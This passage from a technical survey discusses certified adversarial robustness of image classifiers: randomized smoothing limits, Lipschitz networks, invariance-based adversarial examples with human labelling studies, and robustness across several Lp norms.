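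The proof shows that, among all base classifiers that choose the top class 90% of the time at x, the worst for g is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. Moving the input by a distance r towards that boundary lowers the top class's share of the votes to Φ(1.28 − r/σ), which is 78% at r = 0.25 and 50% at r = 0.64. Since f could be that linear classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone.

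Nobody can compute the vote share exactly either, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to pick the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p_A, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance (α) that the certificate is wrong. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, they only establish that p_A is above about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. A curve of certified accuracy drops to zero there, however robust the smoothed classifier is.

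More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues chose the best σ for each bound:

| L2 bound | σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

### Why smoothing struggles under L∞

Dividing an L2 radius by √d gives an L∞ radius, by the inequalities between the norms. On a CIFAR-10 image, where √d is 55.4, the L2 radius of 0.64 becomes an L∞ radius of about 2.9/255. Reaching 8/255 with the same vote share would require the base classifier to choose the right class 90% of the time under noise with σ = 1.36, which is more than the difference between black and white.

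Three papers from 2020 examined whether a different kind of noise could do better. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues studied noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each input value. They proved that, for a large class of such distributions and any p above 2, the largest certifiable Lp radius shrinks with the input dimension d at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d under L∞. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. Noise drawn uniformly from an L1 or L∞ ball does worse, with a certifiable L∞ radius that shrinks like 1/d.

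Blum, Dick and colleagues found in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that the noise must be large in each input value when p is above 2. For an L∞ certificate, σ has to grow in proportion to α√d.

The broadest result comes from Yang, Duan and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. It covers every noise distribution, even one that changes from input to input, and again limits the L∞ radius to a constant times 1/√d. It assumes that

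- the proof uses only the probability of the predicted class under noise
- after smoothing, some classifier can still tell apart any two inputs that are at least 1 apart in the chosen norm.

The second assumption is quite demanding under L∞, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild. Two photographs that differ in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at an L∞ distance of 1. Keeping them distinguishable limits the noise at every resolution, even though image classification does not require distinguishing them.

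Larger images can tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues observed. If we average each 7×7 block of a 224×224 image, we get a 32×32 image with a seventh of the noise. The larger image can therefore take seven times the noise, and since √d is also seven times as large, the L∞ radius stays the same. This fits an experiment by Blum and colleagues, who raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and then 0.24 as the images grew and got similar curves of certified L∞ accuracy for all three. Higher resolution therefore doesn't have to shrink the L∞ radius, but it doesn't enlarge it either, and a 32×32 photograph has little spare detail to absorb noise with a σ of 1.36.

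Dropping the first assumption is another way to avoid the limit. Yang and colleagues mention a method that collects much more information about the base classifier and gets larger radii, but takes 100 times as long. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats the limits as a trade-off between radius and accuracy that a more general framework might avoid. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites evidence that using information about how the vote share changes near x enlarges the certificate.

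### How the proof method decides the metric

Interval propagation starts from a separate range for each input value, and these ranges together form exactly an L∞ ball. Marabou works with linear arithmetic, so Vehicle's tutorial warns that a specification based on Euclidean distance may not be feasible for it. Cohen and colleagues show that with Gaussian smoothing, the set of provably harmless perturbations is exactly an L2 ball.

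For L1, Yang and colleagues found that noise drawn uniformly from a cube works best. At an L1 bound of 4 on ImageNet, it gave 25% certified accuracy, compared with 14% for the previous best method, which used Laplace noise. The best noise need not have the same shape as the ball. The L1 ball is not a cube, and the best noise they tried for L∞, whose ball is a cube, was spherical.

Researchers who certify large networks usually report an L2 bound, whether or not L2 describes what an attacker can do. Most attack-based results for CIFAR-10 use L∞. This difference comes largely from what people can prove, and it makes the two sets of results hard to compare.

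### Lipschitz-constrained networks

Another family of certificates relies on a limit to how fast a network's outputs can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than L·r. Under L2, the certified radius is

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L·√2)

The √2 accounts for one score falling while the other rises. If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 1.2 and 0.5, the radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. The same reasoning applies to Gaussian smoothing, because Φ⁻¹ of the vote share is (1/σ)-Lipschitz. With σ = 0.5, this value changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it can fall from 1.28 to zero only over a distance of at least 0.64.

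Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but it is often too large to be useful. Ten layers that each have a constant of 2 give an L of 1,024. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2 points between its top two scores, but a change to the image of about 0.07 in L2 distance was enough to close it. A network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

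Developers usually get a constant of 1 by making every weight matrix orthogonal, or nearly so. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. A penalty during training only brings the weights close to this. To guarantee it, developers either compute the weights with a formula that always gives a suitable matrix, or use an optimiser that moves only between orthogonal matrices. Orthogonal matrices preserve L2 lengths but not L1 or L∞ lengths, so this method also favours L2. (The general idea carries over to other distances, including the number of edits to a text.)

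A Lipschitz constant of 1 is not enough, because a network with tiny gaps between its scores has tiny certificates. Training therefore penalises any image whose correct score leads by less than √2·α, so the developer has to choose a bound, α, here too. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network and no sampling. The main drawback is that the network's design is restricted. The attention layers in transformers are not Lipschitz, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

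### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the highest certified accuracies for Lipschitz networks. The table compares the paper's model with BRONet, a 2025 Lipschitz network. All bounds are L2, and the CIFAR models used extra synthetic training images.

| Dataset | Model | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
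| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

L2 bounds can't be compared directly with L∞ bounds. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 bound of 36/255 allows a change of less than one grey level per value, and the largest bound in the table, 108/255 (0.42), allows about two. An L∞ bound of 8/255 allows eight. Covering every change within that L∞ bound would take an L2 radius of 1.74, about four times the largest in the table.

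The nearest attack-based benchmark on CIFAR-10 is RobustBench's, at an L2 bound of 0.5, where the best model scores 84.97%. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 0.5 can't exceed the 55.8% it achieves at 0.42, so the gap is at least 29 points. This may be partly because the proofs are loose and partly because networks built for certification are less robust. Attacking LipNeXt would help separate these two causes.

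On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt model has two billion parameters. Hu and colleagues trained separate versions for two bounds and reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at 1.0. The second figure is 8 points above that of the earlier Lipschitz network they compare it with. It is well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues certified at the same bound in 2019 with a smoothed ResNet-50, an estimate based on 500 images. At an L2 bound of 3.0, the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy was 12%, and the strongest attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* left one ImageNet model with 15.5% accuracy. This gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is much smaller than on CIFAR-10, though the two figures come from different networks and the attacked one may not be the best available.

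Certified rankings also depend on the bound. Among CIFAR-10 models trained without synthetic data, an older network called AOL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, 49.0%, while a LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters has 43.3%. At 36/255, LipNeXt leads AOL by 73.2% to 64.0%. Training with synthetic images raised the same LipNeXt model's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%, a gain much larger than the differences between most of the designs.

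### Errors in certifiers

Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing's small chance of a false certificate makes it unsuitable where security is critical. Deterministic certificates can also be wrong, because the software they rely on can have flaws. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code for Leino and colleagues' globally robust networks. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a bound of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

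The usual algorithm for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius too large. In the earlier example, if the estimate were 1 but the true constant were 1.25, the radius of 0.49 should have been 0.40. Rounding can cause similar problems. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers to save time, and Brau and colleagues caution that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

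## When the bound lets the true label change

A correct certificate can still be misleading, because certified accuracy, like robust accuracy, is based on the assumption that every image in the ball has the same true class as the original. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines the consequences when this assumption fails and measures how often it fails on MNIST.

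### The label-preserving radius

Let O(x) be the class that people assign to an input, or ⊥ if they can't assign it to any class. For an input x with label y, the label-preserving radius is the size of the smallest perturbation that turns x into a recognisable member of another class:

α*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

The radius is the distance from an image to the nearest one that people would assign to a different class, such as a 3 changed into a 5. A 3 changed into a smudge doesn't count. The radius depends on the image, the metric and human judgement, but not on the model being tested. The minimum distance is the equivalent measure for a model, taken to the model's decision boundary instead of the human one.

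Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple takes a perturbation of L2 length 19, so the photograph's label-preserving radius is at most 19. Random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch clearly recognisable.

Every L2 bound either includes both the noisy goldfinch and the pineapple or excludes both. If a developer makes a model robust at a bound of 10, both pictures are outside the ball, so the model may still get the noisy goldfinch wrong. At a bound of 20, both are inside, and a model that is robust at that bound has to call the pineapple a goldfinch.

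Tramèr and colleagues distinguish sensitivity-based adversarial examples, such as a goldfinch image that the model misclassifies after noise is added, from invariance-based ones, in which the attacker changes the true class but the model's answer stays the same. For instance, the attacker might alter a goldfinch image to show a pineapple, which the model still classifies as a goldfinch. The definition of an invariance-based example must also bound the size of the change. Otherwise, the attacker could replace a 3 with any ordinary 8 that the model mistakes for a 3.

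### Why a perfect metric is out of reach

Tramèr and colleagues call a metric aligned with human labels if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. The usual norms are far from aligned, even on MNIST. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. One 7 and one 9 were 3.21 apart in L2. Changing every pixel of that 7 by 0.3 would move it 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 in L2, although people can usually still read a digit with that much noise.

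L∞ distance correctly ranks the noisy 7, at 0.3, as closer to the original than the 9, at 0.996. But Goodfellow compared only digits already in the dataset. The label-preserving radius depends on all possible images, and a person may see a 9 long before every pixel matches a 9 from the dataset.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfectly aligned metric is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The proof has two directions:

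- Given an aligned metric, keep one reference image for each class and assign every new image to the class of the nearest reference. Alignment guarantees that the reference from the image's own class is the nearest, so this classifier is always right.
- Given a perfect classifier, define the distance between two images as 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. This metric is aligned.

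An aligned metric would therefore solve the classification problem by itself. But a robustness test needs much less than perfect alignment, which requires any two cats, however different their poses and backgrounds, to be closer together than any cat and any dog. A test with bound α requires only that every image within α of a test image belong to the same class as that image. A small enough bound can meet this condition under an ordinary norm, but it excludes many harmless changes, like the noise on the goldfinch.

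### Changing digits within the usual bounds

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the bounds used on MNIST are small enough by writing a program that tries to change which digit people see. For each test digit, the program takes training digits from other classes and slightly rotates, shifts, shears and resizes them to find a close match.

For L∞, the program then moves every pixel of the test digit towards the matching digit by up to α. For L0, it groups the pixels that differ into clusters and tries changing only some of the clusters, while a generative model scores how much each result looks like the new class. The clustering step halved the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful L0 examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels. The program does not use the classifier under test.

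The researchers ran it on 100 test digits for each norm. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the bound. Forty evaluators then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the evaluators chose the same new digit.

| Bound | Labels changed by the program | Labels changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
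| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% | |

The evaluators agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The L0 result is less certain than the others because the paper reports that 55 labels changed, 34 stayed the same and 18 had no consensus, which adds up to 107 images instead of 100.

The percentages are lower limits. If the program fails to change a digit, some other perturbation within the bound may still do it, as the jump from 37% to 88% at 0.4 shows. At 0.3, the bound that Mądry and colleagues used, even a person with an editor changed only 13 of the 50 digits. The difference between the two bounds is partly due to contrast. At 0.3 an attacker can add a stroke of brightness 0.3 and fade an existing white stroke to 0.7, while at 0.4 the two strokes end up at 0.4 and 0.6, which are much harder to tell apart.

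### Models that keep the old answer

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the altered digits to several models. The table compares an ordinary network, a network trained with PGD at 0.3, and an earlier MNIST defence called Binary-ABS. Robust accuracy is the usual score, based on the original labels. Agreement is the share of successfully changed digits that the model labelled the same way as the evaluators.

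| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| PGD at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

The two defences do well on the usual test at a bound of 0.3, but they agree with people on 0% of the digits whose class has changed. Few digits changed at that bound, so this figure comes from only about twenty images. The ordinary network also missed two thirds of them, so robustness training makes this weakness worse but is not its only cause.

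How much worse the defended network does depends on the ordinary network it is compared with. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an earlier study by the same group, a network defended against L0 perturbations matched people's labels on 38% of the changed digits, and the ordinary network matched them on 54%. In the 2020 study, the L0-defended network again scored 38%, but the ordinary network scored 80%.

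A smaller training bound doesn't remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with PGD at L∞ bounds from 0 to 0.4, and the networks agreed less with people as the bound rose. Even those trained at bounds below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network. The network trained at 0.2 was more likely than the ordinary network to miss real changes of class at 0.3, even though its robust accuracy there was only 6%. Training at a given bound thus made a network miss real changes well beyond that bound, while giving it little protection there against changes that leave the class the same.

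### A certified model that people disagree with

The clearest case is a network by Zhang and colleagues with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at an L∞ bound of 0.4. On 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues generated with a program at that bound, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as its certificate would suggest. But it agreed with the human evaluators on 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with the evaluators 12% of the time.

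A model that never changes its answer would get almost exactly these scores. People saw a new digit in 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones, so such a model would agree with them on the remaining 63% and 12%.

The proof is still correct, so it guarantees that the network misclassifies any image inside the certified ball that people put in another class. The attacker only had to find such an image, not a weakness in the network, and using a better verifier would not have revealed the problem.

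### How a model can be too robust

A model that ignores real differences between digits doesn't make more mistakes on ordinary test images, because MNIST contains only a narrow range of digits. They are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so even an endless supply of them might never include a faint 9 drawn over a fading 7. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that classes lie more than 2α apart, but this doesn't guarantee that the true label stays the same throughout the ball, which also contains images that no dataset includes.

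A model can also rely on clues that happen to predict the label in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This count has little to do with what makes a digit an 8, but it predicts 8s fairly well in MNIST, and changing each pixel by 0.4 hardly affects it.

They make the argument exact with a constructed problem, simplified here to two features. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class. The second is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the class only 50.5% of the time in the world at large, but 95% of the time in a dataset with the unusual cases removed.

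A classifier that uses only the second feature is right on 95% of the dataset, and no L∞ perturbation smaller than 1 can change its answer, so its robust accuracy at a bound of 0.99 is 95%. But a change of slightly more than 0.5 to the first feature flips the true class, so an attacker limited to 0.99 can make the classifier wrong on every input. A developer who looked only at robust accuracy would prefer this classifier to one that uses the first feature and is always right about the true class.

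### Partial remedies

If a model relies on clues that hold only in a tidy dataset, making the dataset less tidy should help. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting each training digit at random before running PGD on it. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the changed digits. As the training bound grew, it also became harder to train a network that scored well on the usual test, which is desirable when that test contains wrong labels. But the networks trained at large bounds still did worse than an ordinary network.

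A more direct approach is to train on the changed digits with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, used Tramèr and colleagues' program to make 500 such digits. The labels that came with the program were unreliable. Retraining an ordinary network on the digits with those labels cut its accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%, so Rauter and colleagues asked ten people to label the images instead.

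| Training | Unaltered digits | PGD at 0.3 | Agreement with people on handmade digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD at 0.3 | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD and changed digits together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows repeat the earlier finding with new networks. They don't retest the human judgments, because the handmade digits and their labels came from Tramèr and colleagues. The last row is a compromise that gains 13 points of agreement but loses 10 points of robust accuracy. Adding the changed digits after PGD training worked less well, with 52.1% accuracy under PGD and 67.0% agreement.

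Both remedies leave the ball as it is. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) divides the ball into the images that keep the original's true label and those that don't. A correct objective would train the model to keep its answer on the first set and change it on the second. Computing that division requires the true label of every image in the ball, so in practice it has to come from people or an approximation.

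### Whether photographs behave like MNIST

MNIST may be unusual, because a digit is a few bright strokes on black and a small edit can change its class. A bound of 0.4 is also large, at 102 grey levels, compared with the usual 8 for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, and they expected other datasets to show the same effect once models for them became robust enough.

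Their examples with photographs don't settle whether the usual ImageNet bounds let the true label change, because the perturbations are much larger than those bounds. The pineapple example required an L2 perturbation of 19, while the usual bound is 3.0. At 3.0 an attacker can change about 12 pixels by half the brightness range, which is rarely enough to hide an object. They also cite work by Co and colleagues in which an L∞ change of 16/255, four times the usual bound, made a cat look like a shower curtain.

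Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, had already tested 399 people recruited online. One group saw unaltered images, another saw attacked images that were not meant to mislead people, and a third saw attacked images that were. Both attacks targeted networks from Mądry and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, the two attacks also used the same bound and differed only in whether the attacker raised or lowered a standard score of visual similarity to the original. For MNIST, a member of the team made the misleading digits by hand.

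| Test | Unaltered | Not meant to mislead people | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| MNIST, L0 of about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |

The table gives the participants' average accuracy. At an L∞ distance of 0.1, or about 25/255, they could identify most of the images from one attack but only about a third of those from the other. This is strong evidence that L∞ distance doesn't determine what people see in photographs. An L2 distance of 6 seemed safe when Sharif and colleagues looked only at the attack that wasn't designed to mislead people.

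However, the true class of the photographs may not have changed. Participants rated their confidence at 4.2 out of 5 for the misleading digits, but only about 3 for the misleading photographs. Many of the photographs may have become unrecognisable instead, which doesn't count towards the label-preserving radius. The bounds are also large, since an L∞ bound of 0.1 is three times the CIFAR-10 standard and an L2 bound of 6 is twelve times RobustBench's.

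*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) later also used large perturbations, on larger photographs. It trained networks at an L2 bound of 3.0 and used them to compute perturbations of length 30. With these perturbations, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Small perturbations computed from ordinary networks had very little effect on people. This supports Tramèr and colleagues' prediction, because it means attacks on more robust models are more likely to change what people see.

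Images can also become unrecognisable while the model still gives the same answer. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changed CIFAR-10 images by an L2 distance of 16 while keeping one network's answer the same every time. A second network classified only 48.5% of the changed images correctly. Adversarial training didn't prevent this. However, only five people took part in the human test, and the distance is 32 times RobustBench's bound.

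There is also a theoretical reason to expect small label-preserving radii. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit for every classifier of n×n images, including a person sorting pictures into classes. For all classes but one, an L2 perturbation of at most a constant times √n can change the class of nearly every image. The largest possible L2 distance between images grows in proportion to n, so the perturbation needed becomes relatively smaller as resolution rises. But the result counts every combination of pixel values as an image. Most of these are noise, and photographs could easily be among the exceptions.

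### Invalid images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark

The best evidence at a standard bound comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its best model, which leads RobustBench's L∞ table, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, so it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. The researchers checked whether people could still classify those images.

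Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified every attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later classified the unaltered versions too. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not.

In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, which suggests that the attack had produced a recognisable member of another class. In one example, a horse came to look like a dog. Only these 280 or so images, almost 3% of the test set, fit Tramèr and colleagues' definition. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

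The three people were right about roughly 64% of the 2,629 attacked images, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to the performance of models of many sizes. These curves level off near 90% too, which the researchers take as a sign that part of the remaining error cannot be removed. Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273) and the human estimate to 96.46%.

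The researchers acknowledge that three raters from their own team are a small and unusual sample, and these raters' judgements decide which images count. Some of the images may also have been hard to recognise from the start. The model misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered test images, so 632 of the 2,629 errors occur without an attack.

The assumption about the other 7,371 images probably overstates human robustness. AutoAttack perturbed those images to fool the model, and nobody searched for perturbations that would fool a person, though Sharif and colleagues did so at their larger bound. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures don't represent how people would perform under direct attack. The 90.46% is better read as an upper estimate, and the share of images whose true class can change within 8/255 may be well above 3%.

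The model's corrected score is uncertain for a different reason. An image is invalid if the perturbation that was tried spoiled it, but another perturbation in the same ball might have fooled the model and left the image recognisable. The model's score over the full test set should be between 73.71%, if such a perturbation exists for all 727 invalid images, and 80.98%, if it exists for none of them.

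Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports similar cases on CIFAR-100. At 8/255, an attack on a defence that Fort had helped to develop changed images of a house and a sea so that both the model and most of a lecture audience classified them as a road and a mountain, respectively. This evidence is anecdotal, because the audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of classes.

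Invalid images also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker attack they used during training could turn a horse into something between a horse and a dog, and the model then learned to classify it as a horse. They suggest removing such images from training as well as from the benchmark. A fixed list of exclusions wouldn't be enough for the benchmark, because AutoAttack produces different images for each model. To compare two defences fairly, people would need to check the images that fooled each one.

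## Several norms together, and perceptual distances

An Lp ball around a photograph can contain images that people would put in another class, and it leaves out many that people could barely distinguish from the original. Some researchers therefore require robustness in several norms at once, so that a model can't score well by resisting only one kind of change. Others replace the norm with a distance meant to reflect how similar two images look to people.

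### Robustness to a union of balls

Suppose an attacker may use either an L∞ perturbation of up to 8/255 or an L1 perturbation of up to 12. The permitted inputs then form the union of two balls. Union accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly throughout this union. To estimate it, researchers attack each input in every norm and count it as robust only if all the attacks fail.

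Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single norm, but it can be lower. If a model withstands L∞ attacks on 60% of images and L1 attacks on 60%, its union accuracy is 60% if it withstands both on the same images, and 20% if no image fails under both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, also define an average over the perturbation types, which is 60% in both cases. They consider the union more appropriate for security, because an attacker can choose whichever type of perturbation works best on each input. They warn that combining two models, each robust to one type, may produce a system that is robust to neither.

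### Why robustness in one norm can rule out another

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones centred at 0.05 times the label. It also shows that two kinds of robustness can conflict.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands L∞ perturbations of up to 0.1, but an L1 attacker with a bound of 2 can reverse that feature and reduce accuracy to zero. A classifier that adds up the weak features is instead vulnerable to the L∞ attack, which reverses the sign of their sum. An L1 change of 2 has little effect on this classifier because the sum is about 500 for a positive input.

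Tramèr and Boneh prove that every other classifier has the same limitation. The L∞ attacker can make the weak features of a positive input look like those of a negative one, and the L1 attacker can reverse the strong feature of a negative input. Both altered inputs follow exactly the same distribution, so a classifier cannot distinguish them, and any answer it gives is right for only one of them. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" already reaches that limit, with 50% under each attack.

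A similar conflict exists between L∞ perturbations and small shifts of the image. Suppose the features form a grid. An attacker who can shift the grid by up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak ones. A model could ignore all 49 positions, but it would then depend on the weak features, which the L∞ attacker controls.

Real images can be less difficult than this. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, models that Tramèr and Boneh trained against several perturbation types usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained against each type alone. Training against L1, L2 and L∞ together on MNIST gave much worse results. The network resisted gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks only because its gradients didn't lead to effective perturbations, and attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%.

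An attacker can also mix perturbation types, for instance by using half of the L∞ bound and half of the L1 bound. This gives no advantage against a linear classifier. Each half moves the score half as far as the full perturbation would, so the mixture does no better than the stronger of the two full perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh found that CIFAR-10 networks behave similarly. However, mixing L∞ perturbations with rotations and shifts can do more damage than either alone, even against a linear model. A union accuracy that includes spatial changes can therefore overstate robustness to an attacker who combines them with L∞ perturbations.

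### Training against several norms

Tramèr and Boneh extend adversarial training to several norms with two strategies, both of which attack every training image once in each norm. The "max" strategy then trains on the altered version with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. With three norms, either strategy takes about three times as many attack steps as ordinary adversarial training.

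Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found that these strategies often leave a model strong in one norm and weak in another. Separate attacks also fail to use the whole union, because each one searches only its own ball. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, builds a single perturbation. Each iteration has three parts:

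1. From the current perturbation, take one step for each norm, as PGD does. The L1 step concentrates on the values with the largest gradients.
2. Project each result into the ball for its own norm.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss and start the next iteration from there.

A perturbation can begin in the L1 ball and finish in the L∞ ball. On CIFAR-10, with bounds of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, Maini and colleagues reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the simpler strategies. On MNIST, with bounds of 0.3, 2.0 and 10, they reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for the best earlier method.

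Later methods try to reduce the conflict between norms or the computation required. E-AT, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, trains only on L1 and L∞ attacks. RAMP, by Jiang and Singh, trains the model to give similar outputs under attacks in different norms. *Generalist++*, by Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), trains a separate copy of the network for each norm, keeps a running average of the copies' weights, and periodically restarts every copy from that average.

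### How the bounds determine union accuracy

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, compare several of these methods on CIFAR-10 at two sets of bounds. Their own method penalizes correlations between the network's weights, and here they add it to RAMP. The figures are percentages, and the attacks come from AutoAttack.

| Bounds (L∞, L2, L1) | Method | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
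| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | E-AT | 87.2 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | Tramèr and Boneh | 85.6 | 72.1 | 63.6 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | RAMP | 86.3 | 73.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | RAMP with S2O | 87.1 | 73.6 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | E-AT | 83.5 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 25.5 |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | Tramèr and Boneh | 74.6 | 42.9 | 35.7 | 50.3 | 35.6 |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | RAMP | 74.4 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 37.1 |
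| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | RAMP with S2O | 74.9 | 43.4 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 37.5 |

In every row, union accuracy is within 0.1 points of the lowest single-norm accuracy, so nearly every image classified correctly under the most damaging attack is also classified correctly under the others. The lowest accuracy is under L1 at the smaller bounds and under L2 at the larger ones.

The sizes of the balls explain much of this. A CIFAR-10 perturbation that changes no value by more than 2/255 has an L2 length of at most 55.4 × 2/255, or 0.43. The smaller L∞ ball therefore lies inside the L2 ball of radius 0.5, so including it adds nothing to the union. This isn't true of Maini and colleagues' bounds, where an L∞ perturbation of 0.03 can have an L2 length of 1.66.

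The L1 bound is 12 in both sets, but the L2 bound is 0.5 in one and 1.5 in the other. An L1 change of 12 spread evenly over k values has an L2 length of 12/√k, so it fits within the L2 bound of 0.5 only if k is at least 576, and within the bound of 1.5 if k is at least 64. Tripling the L2 bound therefore brings many more of the perturbations allowed by the L1 bound inside the L2 ball, which also contains many that the L1 bound excludes.

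E-AT's low score at the larger bounds probably comes from the same source. For a linear classifier, resisting L1 and L∞ attacks guarantees some resistance to L2 attacks. Since ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁ · ‖w‖∞, the formula for the distance to a linear boundary gives

L2 distance ≥ √(L1 distance × L∞ distance)

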